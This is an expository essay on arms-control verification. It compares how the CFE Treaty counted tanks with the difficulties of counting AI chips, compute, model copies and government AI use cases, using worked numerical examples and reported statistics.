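# Why computing power and AI models are hard to count the way tanks are counted

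## What makes tanks countable?

In arms control, states agree to limit the weapons they develop, build, hold or use. A treaty that limits numbers requires a count, so each government reports how many tanks, guns or aircraft it has, and the others check the report as best they can. Arms registers collect similar figures without setting a limit. The weapons a state reports as its own are its holdings, and their sum is its national total.

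Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, attribute much of the difficulty of arms control for artificial intelligence (AI) to checking, since a weapon with clever software can look just like one without it. Before reporting their AI holdings, states would also have to decide what to count. Tanks are a good place to begin because states counted them for years under detailed rules.

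### The tank count in the CFE Treaty

Sixteen members of NATO and six of the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in Paris on 19 November 1990. It came into force two years later and applied from the Atlantic to the Urals. To remove the capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensive action, the signatories set equal ceilings for the two groups of states on five categories of equipment: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters.

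The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993) defines a battle tank as a tracked armoured fighting vehicle that weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and carries a gun of at least 75 millimetres calibre that can turn through a full circle. Unladen weight excludes fuel, ammunition, crew and removable armour, so it doesn't depend on what the vehicle is carrying. New wheeled vehicles that meet the other criteria also count. The definition refers more loosely to heavy firepower and cross-country mobility, but borderline cases depend mostly on the numerical thresholds. A list of existing types settles nearly all other cases. It runs from the Soviet T-34 of the Second World War to the American M-1, and every version of a listed type counts as a tank. The parties exchanged technical data and photographs for the listed types, so an inspector who recognised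 a vehicle did not need to weigh it.

Each group could hold 20,000 battle tanks. No more than 16,500 of these could be in active units, and the rest had to be kept in fenced storage sites. A single state could hold at most 13,300, about a third of the two groups' combined limit of 40,000. The count excluded tanks still being manufactured, tanks in historical collections, tanks that a state used only for research and development, and a few other classes, such as tanks crossing the area within seven days. The total therefore depended on agreed rules and was somewhat lower than the actual number of tanks on the continent.

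The yearly report followed the treaty's *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information*. On 15 December each state sent the others its holdings as of the coming 1 January. The report gave the total number of tanks and the number of each type, then broke these down by military unit and location, with map coordinates. A division's total had to equal the sum of the holdings of the units under it. Each state also reported how many tanks had entered and left service over the past twelve months, and how many had moved into or out of the treaty area, so the others could check one year's total against the last.

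Inspectors then visited the declared sites. A state could not refuse these inspections, and it got as little as 36 hours' notice of a team of up to nine people. The inspectors could bring binoculars, cameras and tape measures. According to the inspection rules that the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office printed with the treaty, they had only the access to equipment they needed to confirm its number and type by eye, and their hosts could cover sensitive items. Escorts could refuse them entry to a building whose only entrances were personnel doors up to two metres wide. This barely limited the count of battle tanks, which are too wide for such doors.

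The treaty no longer operates. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2007) announced that Russia had suspended all its activities under it from 12 December 2007, including the supply of information. The UK government's *Vehicle & Aircraft Holdings within the scope of the Conventional Armed Forces* (2016), a statistical release on treaty equipment, still had no Russian figures almost nine years later. Russia withdrew on 7 November 2023, and NATO's members responded by suspending their own participation. The dispute was mainly over deployments in eastern Europe and the ratification of an updated treaty, and there was little disagreement about how to count a tank.

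### Five counting conditions

A national total of tanks meant something because tanks met, or nearly met, five conditions. No article of the treaty lists them. They are a reconstruction from the way its counting rules work:

1. Observers can tell the items apart, and duplicating one is costly.
2. The items are alike enough to share a unit.
3. Each item belongs to one state, and plainly to that state's armed forces.
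4. Holdings change slowly compared with the interval between reports.
5. More items means more of whatever the total is there to show.

Tanks meet condition 1 about as well as anything could. A tank is in one place at a time, and the inspection rules depend on this. If inspectors found fewer tanks at a site than the state had notified, the escorts had to tell them where the missing ones were. If the shortfall was more than 15 per cent, the team could inspect that place next. Adding a tank means building another hull and gun, and removing one from the count also took physical work. A state that turned a tank into a target for gunnery practice first had to weld or cut the breech of the gun, sever one of the mountings that hold it in the turret, and cut sections out of both sides of the hull. By contrast, Lamberth and Scharre point out that a state could update its software once the inspectors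 had left, which is far quicker than building another missile.

Tanks meet condition 2 only roughly. A T-34 and an M-1 each count as one tank, though no commander would trade them one for one. The negotiators accepted this, but they limited the problem by setting a minimum weight and calibre, which excluded the lightest vehicles, and by having states report numbers by type as well as the total. Anyone who distrusted the common unit could therefore weight the types differently. The treaty also has separate ceilings for tanks, helicopters and three other categories, with no grand total, presumably because nobody could have agreed on how to convert helicopters into tanks.

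Tanks easily meet both parts of condition 3. The treaty assigned each tank to the state whose forces held it, wherever in the treaty area it stood. The UK government reported that the number of tanks the United States declared in Europe had risen from 61 to 108 since 2015, and these counted as American although they were in other countries. The data sheets also named the host state, and a 1999 agreement to adapt the treaty, reproduced in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad (2001), would have set both national and territorial ceilings. Tanks are also easy to assign to the armed forces because they have almost no civilian use. Interior ministries sometimes hold armoured vehicles, but the counting rules included their tanks in the limits while exempting their personnel carriers. The main classification problem was with vehicles that looked like troop carriers but could not carry an infantry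 squad, rather than with tanks.

Condition 4 requires holdings to change slowly. If a holding grows by a fraction *g* each year, a report that is *t* years old understates it by a factor of (1 + *g*) to the power *t*. British battle tanks fell by 23 per cent between 2009 and 2016, by the UK government's figures, which is less than 4 per cent a year on average, so a year-old report would have been wrong by a few per cent. If a holding doubled every year, a year-old report would show half of what was there. The treaty's calendar relied on slow change, as states could sign off in mid-December on a figure for 1 January because they knew what they would have in a fortnight.

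The jump in American tanks shows that a small holding can change quickly, by transport if not by production. The *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information* had a second, faster reporting requirement for such cases. A state had to tell the others within five days when a unit's holdings in any category changed by 10 per cent or more.

Tanks also meet condition 5 only roughly. The ceilings were meant to make a surprise attack or a large offensive harder, so the total had to track the ability to mount one. Other things equal, an army with 10,000 tanks can attack on a larger scale than an army with 5,000, but crews, fuel, air cover and the age of the tanks also matter, and people disputed how well tank totals measured fighting power. The separate limit on active units seems intended to bring the figure closer to its purpose, because a tank kept behind a fence, whose removal generally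 required 42 days' notice, is of little use in a surprise attack.

The conditions fail in different ways. If items are easy to copy, or if two states can both claim the same one, the count will be wrong. If holdings change fast, a correct count soon becomes outdated. Better inspection or more frequent reports may help with these problems. They can't help if the items are too unlike each other, or if having more of them doesn't mean having more of anything in particular, because then even a perfectly accurate count gives little information.

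### The terms for AI

An AI chip is a processor built for AI work, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Chips are physical objects made in factories, so they are the part of AI that most resembles a tank. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres. Many also rent out the capacity over a network, and this rented capacity is called the cloud.

Compute is computing power used for AI, and the word covers two quantities that are easy to confuse. The first is the amount of work done, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The second is the capacity of a chip or data centre, measured in FLOP/s, the number of such operations it can do per second. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines "large-scale" separately for each. A data centre is large-scale when its capacity matches that of thousands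 of advanced AI chips, and a use of compute is large-scale when the work would keep thousands of such chips busy for several months.

An H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s at a precision common in training (precision is the number of bits a chip uses for each number). Ten thousand of these chips have a combined peak of about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. At full speed for a hundred days, or 8.64 million seconds, they would perform about 8.64 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. In practice they would do a good deal less, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Their capacity can be counted on any given day, as a stock of tanks can, but a figure for the work they do is useful only if it comes with the period it covers.

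The chips produce a model, a trained AI program. Whatever a model has learned is in its weights, the numbers that make it up, which its developer stores as a file. Training means making the model, and inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Lamberth and Scharre describe leading models as the product of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, whereas using a trained model for a task generally takes much less compute. Inference for a great many users can still fill a large data centre, so Baker and colleagues treat deployment as potentially large-scale in its own right.

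### Quantities that add and quantities that do not

Only some of these quantities are additive, meaning that the value for two separate collections taken together is the sum of the values for each. In symbols, *Q*(*A* and *B* together) = *Q*(*A*) + *Q*(*B*), where collections *A* and *B* have no item in common. Mass is additive, so a 40-tonne tank and a 50-tonne tank together weigh 90 tonnes. The number of tanks and the number of chips are also additive. The rule that a division's total equals the sum of its units' holdings is this equation applied to military units. The collections must have no item in common because a chip that appears in two reports makes the sum too large.

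Temperature does not add. Pouring a litre of water at 40 degrees into another litre at 40 degrees gives two litres, still at 40 degrees. Nobody is tempted to add up the temperatures of a country's lakes, but people are tempted to add up the scores of AI models, because so much of what they want to know about a model comes as a score.

Suppose a country has two AI models that each answer 70 of the 100 questions in a test correctly. Adding the scores gives 140, which doesn't measure anything the country has. If the models get the same 70 questions right, the second adds nothing to the first. If they miss different questions, together they cover all 100, but only someone who knows which model to trust on each question could use that. The pair can answer between 70 and 100 of the questions correctly, and the two scores alone don't determine how many. Averaging doesn't work either, because acquiring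 a third model that scores 40 would lower the average from 70 to 60, although the country has lost nothing. Its best score would still be 70, which is sensible to report but isn't calculated by adding.

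## Can AI models be counted?

Models' scores can't be added together, and the models themselves are also hard to count, although they have names and release dates and a government could in principle list the ones it holds. Condition 1 requires that observers can tell the listed items apart and that duplicating one is costly. A model's weights are a file, which is hard for observers to tell apart from other files and costs little to copy.

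### The cost of a copy

Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. One example is DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which has 671 billion parameters, the individual numbers in the weights. At one byte per parameter, the file is 671 gigabytes, or 5,368 gigabits, so a link that carries 10 gigabits per second can transfer it in 537 seconds, about nine minutes. In 36 hours, the shortest notice of a CFE inspection, the same link could send 241 complete copies.

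Training the model took far more computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that R1's training used about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would take eleven or twelve days to do this. Anyone who copies the model doesn't have to repeat the training, and needs no AI chips until they run the copy.

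Removal is just as hard to check. When a state cut up a tank in front of witnesses, they knew it had one tank fewer, but witnesses who watch a state delete a model file learn only that one copy is gone, not whether others remain.

An open-weight model can also be in every country at once, so adding up national totals counts it more than once. Suppose country A has downloaded 40 open models and developed 10 that it keeps to itself, while country B has the same 40 and 3 of its own. Their reported totals of 50 and 43 add up to 93, but only 53 different models exist. A third country with no AI industry could download the same 40 models, each the size of R1, in six hours and report only three fewer than B.

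Leaving open models out of the count would avoid the repetition, but it would also ignore much of what countries can use. According to *Data Insights*, a series from the AI research group Epoch AI, the best open-weight model in October 2026 had the cyber capabilities that the best closed models had shown six or seven months earlier. Closed models are somewhat easier to count, since the developer guards the weights and knows where it has put them. Even so, a developer may keep copies in many data centres, and a thief who copies the file leaves the original in place, so the theft would not change the number of copies the owner reports.

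One could count different models instead of copies. The CFE Treaty similarly listed types of tank, but the negotiators used the list to recognise tanks, and nobody assumed that an army with five types was stronger than an army with one. The number of different models would also be a poor measure of strength, and counting them would first require a rule for telling one model from another.

### What is one model?

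Product names are a poor guide to the number of AI models because one model can have more than one name. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two products in its title as the same model with different levels of safeguards. One is on general sale, while the other is open only to customers in special access programmes.

The files are no better. Developers and their customers routinely turn one model into others, in several ways:

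- Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a small amount of data, to suit the model to a task or change how it behaves.
- Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits. R1 at half a byte per parameter takes up about 336 gigabytes.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more models.
- Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, so that the new model picks up some of the old one's abilities without sharing any of its weights.

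An inspector could recognise an exact copy of a model by its checksum, a short code that a computer calculates from the contents of a file. But changing a single weight changes the checksum without noticeably changing what the model does, so anyone could make a copy with a different checksum in seconds. To count models, inspectors would therefore have to judge how much a copy must change before it counts as a different model.

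The European Union has had to make that judgement because its AI Act puts legal duties on the providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that distillation, quantisation and merging make it hard to say where a model begins and ends. The Commission therefore counts each large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that builds a model's general abilities, as one model. Any later changes the provider makes, before or after release, are treated as part of the same model.

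Outsiders who modify a model face a different test. They become the provider of the modified model if their modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For R1, the threshold would be about 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, based on the estimate by Scher and colleagues. Hardly anyone fine-tunes on that scale, and the Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold for now. Its *General FAQ* describes this as intended, since most adaptations should not trigger a provider's duties.

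The Commission chose a relative test because a given amount of new training data takes more compute on a bigger model. It also called the test indicative. The deciding factor is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale harm that the most advanced models could cause. The test seems a reasonable way to decide who must file paperwork, but it gives some odd results when used to count models. Three companies in succession could each add 30 per cent of the original model's training compute, 90 per cent in all, without any of them exceeding the threshold.

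Whether a modifier becomes a provider can also depend on what it can find out. A modifier that can neither learn nor estimate the original's training compute must use a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP if the original counts as a model with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP if it doesn't. R1 is below the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Unless the Commission had classified it that way on other grounds, its fixed threshold would be about 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a fortieth of the threshold for a company that knew the true number. The same fine-tuning could therefore make a company a provider if it couldn't learn or estimate R1's training compute, but not if it knew the figure.

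Different ways of counting models can give very different totals. In a hypothetical case, a company does one pre-training run and releases three versions of the result, each at full size and in two compressed sizes. Another 500 people fine-tune one of the versions and post the results. That makes 509 files, but only one model under the Commission's rule. Hugging Face, the best-known public repository for models, listed more than two million in late 2025, and many of these were variants of one another. A national total based on listings would mostly measure how much people post.

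The pre-training run is probably the best available unit for counting models. It happens once, it occupies a great many chips for weeks, and a developer is unlikely to do one unknowingly. But two versions from a single run may differ greatly because of later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes this later stage, reinforcement learning, as teaching a model to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Distillation causes the opposite problem. If a rival does its own pre-training run on text that R1 produced, counting by pre-training runs would treat the result as a new model, however much of its ability came from R1.

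### Counting the copies that can run

A model file does nothing until someone loads it onto chips, so a state might instead count running copies, meaning the separate streams of output a model can produce at once. Unlike files, running copies are scarce because each one needs compute.

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word. Each token takes roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every active parameter. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for that token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, and R1 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion. The number of copies that a stock of chips can run is then

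copies = *C* × *u* ÷ (2 × *N* × *s*)

where *C* is the chips' combined peak capacity in FLOP/s, *u* is utilisation (the share of that peak they achieve), *N* is the number of active parameters and *s* is the number of tokens per second that each copy writes.

At 8-bit precision, an H100 has a peak of about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, twice its peak at the precision common in training. A million H100s therefore have a peak of 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, of which 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> does useful work at 10 per cent utilisation. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per token, or 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s to write 50 tokens per second, so the million H100s could run 20 million copies of it.

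Even with the number of chips fixed, the figure changes with every other assumption. If each copy writes 100 tokens per second, there are 10 million copies. If the model instead has 37 billion active parameters, as R1 does, there are 54 million. Total output is a bit steadier, since it doesn't depend on the speed of each copy. Here it is a billion tokens per second, but they come from one particular model, and a token from a weak model may be worth much less than one from a strong model. A state that declared 20 million running copies would in effect be declaring its chips and three choices about how to use them.

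The formula's largest omission is memory. Chips must hold all of a model's weights, including the inactive ones, as well as working notes on the text each copy has processed. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so R1 at one byte per parameter needs at least nine of them just to load. Once loaded, one set of weights can serve many copies at once, so the 20 million copies do not need 20 million sets of weights.

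Limited memory can greatly reduce the number of copies. Suppose the model with 100 billion active parameters has a trillion parameters in all, at one byte each. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 280 after the weights are loaded. The formula gives 320 copies for these chips, so each would have less than 0.9 gigabytes for its notes. Long documents can require several times as much. If each copy needed 5 gigabytes, only 56 would fit, and the million chips would run 3.5 million copies rather than 20 million. The way the chips are linked also matters. A forum comment in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* argues that developers who want to serve models with tens of trillions of parameters will need Google's TPUs or a comparable system. So two countries with equal peak capacity could run very different numbers of copies of the same model.

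The formula also leaves out the work of reading a user's input and the extra operations per token as a text gets longer. The assumed utilisation of 10 per cent roughly accounts for some of this work, and for the time chips spend fetching weights from memory. The answer is proportional to that percentage, which nobody outside a data centre can easily check.

### Counting only the largest models

Counting only models above some level of training compute might solve the problem of variants and small downloads. A minimum of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would serve the same purpose as the minimum weight did for tanks. Few models meet it, and their developers are well known in the field.

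The AI Act already has a reporting duty of this kind. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that a model will reach it, and must estimate the training compute to two significant figures. This comes close to a treaty notification, except that it covers models offered on the EU market, wherever their providers are based. The Commission therefore learns who sells large models in Europe, but does not get a list of Europe's own models.

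It also relies on the provider's calculations, because inspectors can't determine training compute from a file of weights the way they could check a tank's gun with a tape measure. The Commission notes that compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. The file contains the parameters but no record of how many examples were used.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would pass various compute thresholds. They report that about 30 publicly available models were above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in April 2025, and 2 were above 10<sup>26</sup>. They projected that the world's total AI compute would grow by a median of about 4.1 times a year. They assigned 40 per cent of it to training models for release, falling to 30 per cent from 2027, and divided that share between large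 and small models in the proportions of 2017 to 2023. They ran the calculation a thousand times with varying assumptions. The table gives their median count of models released by the end of each year, with the range that covers 90 per cent of the runs.

| Training compute | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
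| Above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

When Kumar and Manning ran their method on 2020 to 2023, the real counts fell inside its ranges. This is a fairly weak test, because they had fitted the method to data from the same years. The data come from Epoch AI's list of notable models, which includes only models that are, for example, highly cited, widely used or expensive to train. Kumar and Manning say this tends to make their medians too low, though less so near the top, where nearly every model is notable.

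Even if the forecast is right, the count depends heavily on the threshold. The median for the end of 2026 is 77 models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and 24 above 10<sup>26</sup>. The count above a fixed threshold also rises quickly. Going by the medians, a report a year out of date would show 45 models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP when there were 77, which is a poor result on condition 4. Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, counting each year's new models that came within a factor of ten of the largest so far. That gives a steady median of 14 to 16 a year. But a model can drop below a moving threshold without changing, so this count reflects how crowded the top of the field is more than what anyone holds.

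The harder problem is that a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP may miss important models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with less compute than this. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave further details in remarks covered by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some had used well under 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A count using that threshold would therefore leave out most of the models that a leading developer released that year.

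McCandlish added that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, and that large developers usually keep their figures secret for competitive reasons. A public list of models by training compute consists largely of these outside estimates, so it may well place some models on the wrong side of a regulatory threshold. Anthropic has responded by recommending, since June 2026, that rules for large developers apply from a lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most others. That threshold would still exclude R1, at about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that Scher and colleagues put at about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Any government can download these two models, but not Claude.

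Counts of released models also leave out models that companies have built but not released. Kaplan's essay came with charts of Anthropic's models over time, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report, identifies three points on them as models the company had not released, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude on sale. OpenAI's chief scientist had published a similar chart two weeks earlier, which also included an unreleased model from November. An outside count in early December would have missed all four if the two companies had not chosen to mention them.

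Training compute can be added up, since each run happens once and its operations belong to no other run. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg adds up the estimates in Epoch AI's list by country and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of the total. When organisations from several countries made a model together, Poleg splits its compute equally between those countries to avoid double counting. Poleg warns that the result describes a selected database. It also shows where organisations made the models, which doesn't show who has an open-weight model now.

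Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, propose limiting training runs rather than the number of models a state may hold. Their draft prohibits new runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and requires approval for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. To enforce this, it would require monitoring of any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. This seems the right approach for anyone who needs a number that can be checked, because a training run uses chips in a building that inspectors can visit, while the finished model fits on a disk.

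### Government inventories of AI systems

A government might still be able to count the AI it uses, whoever made the models. The United States has tried this for both military and civilian AI.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) examined the Defense Department's first inventory of its AI activities and found that it left out classified ones. Officials said later phases would deal with such gaps, but the department had no overall plan for producing a complete and accurate inventory. It also had no timeline for agreeing on common AI terms across its branches, and without common terms two offices could describe the same thing differently.

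GAO made seven recommendations, the department accepted them all, and GAO has since closed six as implemented. The department issued a memo on common terms in September 2023. It later gave the White House budget office a plan with milestones for recording its AI investments. GAO accepted this as the missing roadmap for the inventory and closed that recommendation, which didn't mean that the inventory itself was complete. The recommendation still open is to issue guidance on which part of the department is responsible for what. The department had not published the directive for this by August 2025, when it reorganised the office in charge.

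US civilian agencies have to report their AI "use cases" publicly every year. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) explains that this requirement comes from several laws and orders, including the 2023 defence authorisation act and an April 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The memo exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from listing individual uses, so the fullest public inventory omits the part of government most relevant to arms control.

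OMB released the inventory for 2025 on 14 April 2026. It lists 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies, up 105 per cent from 1,757 the year before. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) also counts just over 3,600 for 2025, but gives the rise as 69 per cent and the number of agencies as 41. A rise of 69 per cent implies a 2024 total of about 2,130, which is some 370, or about a fifth, more than 1,757, though both totals are based on the government's published lists.

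It is also unclear how much of the rise was new AI. NASA reported 425 use cases, up from about 18 the year before, based on the increase of about 2,260 per cent reported by the news site FedScoop. NASA alone accounted for more than a fifth of the increase from 1,757. Asked whether better reporting or new uses explained the growth, Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop, "It's probably both and also NASA." Earlier totals have the same problem. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that use cases at 11 agencies nearly doubled from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, but OMB had clarified its reporting guidance in 2024, and Brookings thinks this probably explains part of the growth. In another review, GAO told fifteen civilian agencies to fix incomplete inventories.

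The inventory also includes projects that are not yet in use, whereas the CFE count left out unfinished tanks. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 3,611 use cases, about half. Some agencies don't give their entries permanent identifiers, so it can be hard to tell whether this year's entry is last year's under a new name.

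Clearer instructions and a serial number for each entry could fix most of these faults, but the unit being counted, the use case, is harder to fix. An agency that gives every employee the same chatbot can report one use case, and so can an office with a program that sorts its mail. According to Brookings, the Social Security Administration, which pays benefits to tens of millions of people, had about 33 use cases in 2025, a thirteenth of NASA's number.

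## What unit can add unlike chips, and how long does the total stay true?

AI chips avoid the main problem with counting models because nobody can copy a chip over a network. Each chip is in one place at a time, so chips meet condition 1 about as well as tanks do. Condition 2, which requires items alike enough to share a unit, is harder to meet. In Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, a set of estimated sales figures, one Nvidia B200 has as much computing power as 17 H20s, slower chips that Nvidia designed to stay within US export limits. Condition 4 is also a problem, because manufacturers sell far more computing power each year than the year before.

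### Four ways to add up chips

There are at least four units to choose from. In the formulas below, *n* is the number of chips of one type and *r* is the peak operations per second of one such chip. Each national total is the sum over all chip types.

- Number of chips: *n*
- FLOP/s at a stated precision: *n* × *r*, with *r* at that precision
- H100-equivalents: *n* × *r* ÷ *r*<sub>H100</sub>, with both speeds at 8-bit precision
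- Total processing performance (TPP), from US export rules: *n* × *r* × *b*, with *r* in trillions and *b* the number of bits per operation

China's government publishes its official total in FLOP/s, but a figure in FLOP/s means little without the precision. An H100's peak speed at 8 bits is twice its speed at 16. Nvidia also advertises "sparse" speeds, which are twice the "dense" speeds because the chip skips some of the numbers that are zero. A government could therefore truthfully declare three different figures for the same H100s, the highest four times the lowest, depending on the precision and whether it used sparse speeds.

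H100-equivalents fix these choices in advance. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses each chip's peak speed at dense 8-bit operations, on the understanding that AI companies now widely use 8-bit numbers for inference and the largest developers also train with them. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses its 16-bit speed instead. Dividing by the speed of an H100 makes the totals easier to picture but doesn't change the ratio between two countries' totals.

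TPP counts an operation on 16-bit numbers as more work than one on 8-bit numbers. When a chip supports several precisions, the US rules use whichever gives the highest result. They mostly apply TPP to one chip at a time, to decide whether its seller needs a licence. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department published a rule that would have added up TPP by country. Many countries could each have imported a total of about 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. The department announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule.

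Suppose a country has 100,000 chips of four types. The table gives their published peak speeds in trillions of dense operations per second. TPU v4 is an older Google chip that is no faster at 8 bits than at 16.

| Chip | Number | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | H100-equivalents each | TPP each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 40,000 | 275 | 275 | 0.14 | 4,400 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 148 | 296 | 0.15 | 2,368 |
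| H100 | 20,000 | 989 | 1,979 | 1 | 15,832 |
| TPUv7 | 10,000 | 2,307 | 4,614 | 2.33 | 36,912 |

Multiplying by the number of chips and adding up gives the country's totals, along with the share that each type contributes.

| Unit | National total | TPU v4 | H20 | H100 | TPUv7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| 16-bit FLOP/s | 5.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 19% | 8% | 34% | 40% |
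| 8-bit operations per second | 1.06 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 10% | 8% | 37% | 44% |
| H100-equivalents | 53,400 | 10% | 8% | 37% | 44% |
| TPP | 933 million | 19% | 8% | 34% | 40% |

The shares change most between counting chips and using any other unit. The TPUv7s are a tenth of the chips but at least 40 per cent of the computing power by every other measure. The choice among the other units matters less. Epoch AI notes that it usually makes no difference, because a chip's speed generally doubles when the length of its numbers halves. This is true of three of the four types here, but not of the TPU v4, whose share is almost twice as large at 16 bits as at 8.

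New chips can also break the pattern. Nvidia's B300 has the same 8-bit speed as the B200, about 2.5 times that of an H100, but it is faster at 4 bits, where it does about 15,000 trillion operations per second. That gives it a TPP of 60,000, or 3.8 times an H100's. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 541,000 B300s in the third quarter of 2025. That is 1.37 million H100-equivalents by the 8-bit formula, but 2.05 million by TPP.

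Every formula except the chip count also needs an agreed peak speed. For Huawei's Ascend 910B, You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, found published 16-bit speeds from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, depending on the variant. They found no published 8-bit speed for its successor, the 910C, so they assumed about twice the 16-bit speed. Even if every chip were accounted for, a million 910Bs could equal 283,000 to 404,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the speed used.

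### Chinese chips and Chinese compute

The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. Epoch AI estimates that in the first quarter of 2025, Nvidia sold about 362,000 H20s and a combined 329,000 H100s and closely related H200s. Nvidia sold more H20s, but they added only 54,000 H100-equivalents, a sixth of what the H100s and H200s added.

Because Nvidia designed the H20 for China, this affects comparisons between countries. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 per cent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts China's share of the chips at about 18 per cent. It attributes the gap between China's share of chips and its share of compute to export controls and China's reliance on weaker chips.

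If both shares are right, the average AI chip in China has about half the peak speed of the average chip elsewhere. The rest of the world has four to five times as many chips as China, but nine times as much compute. A treaty that limited the number of chips would therefore rely on a count that greatly understates the United States' lead over China in compute, and it would give both countries a reason to replace their chips with faster ones.

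Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives a lower Chinese share, just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. It uses the same unit but covers compute that Chinese companies own and leaves out smuggled chips. Comparing Chinese shares therefore means checking which chips each source counts as Chinese, as well as the unit.

### Why inference capacity grew faster than peak speed

H100-equivalents measure how fast chips can do arithmetic. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses them for lack of a better unit, but warns that they leave out memory and software. That omission now makes a large difference. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the world's chip capacity for agentic inference (running AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A total in H100-equivalents would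 therefore have missed a further 1.8-fold increase in capacity for one of the chips' main uses.

The index behind the 4.6 figure, introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Memory matters because a chip has to fetch numbers before it can calculate with them. They are usually stored in high-bandwidth memory next to the processor, and an H100 can read from it at 3.35 terabytes per second.

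The model in the earlier example has 100 billion active parameters and 5 gigabytes of working notes for each running copy. An H100 at its 8-bit peak can do the arithmetic for one token in 0.1 milliseconds, but reading the notes takes 1.5 milliseconds, 15 times as long. Doubling the memory speed would therefore nearly halve the total time, while doubling the arithmetic speed would hardly change it.

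The chip must also read the weights, but one reading can serve many users if the chip produces a token for each of them at once. Every user's notes are different, so the chip must read each set separately. Agents add to this reading because they carry a long record of earlier steps into each new one.

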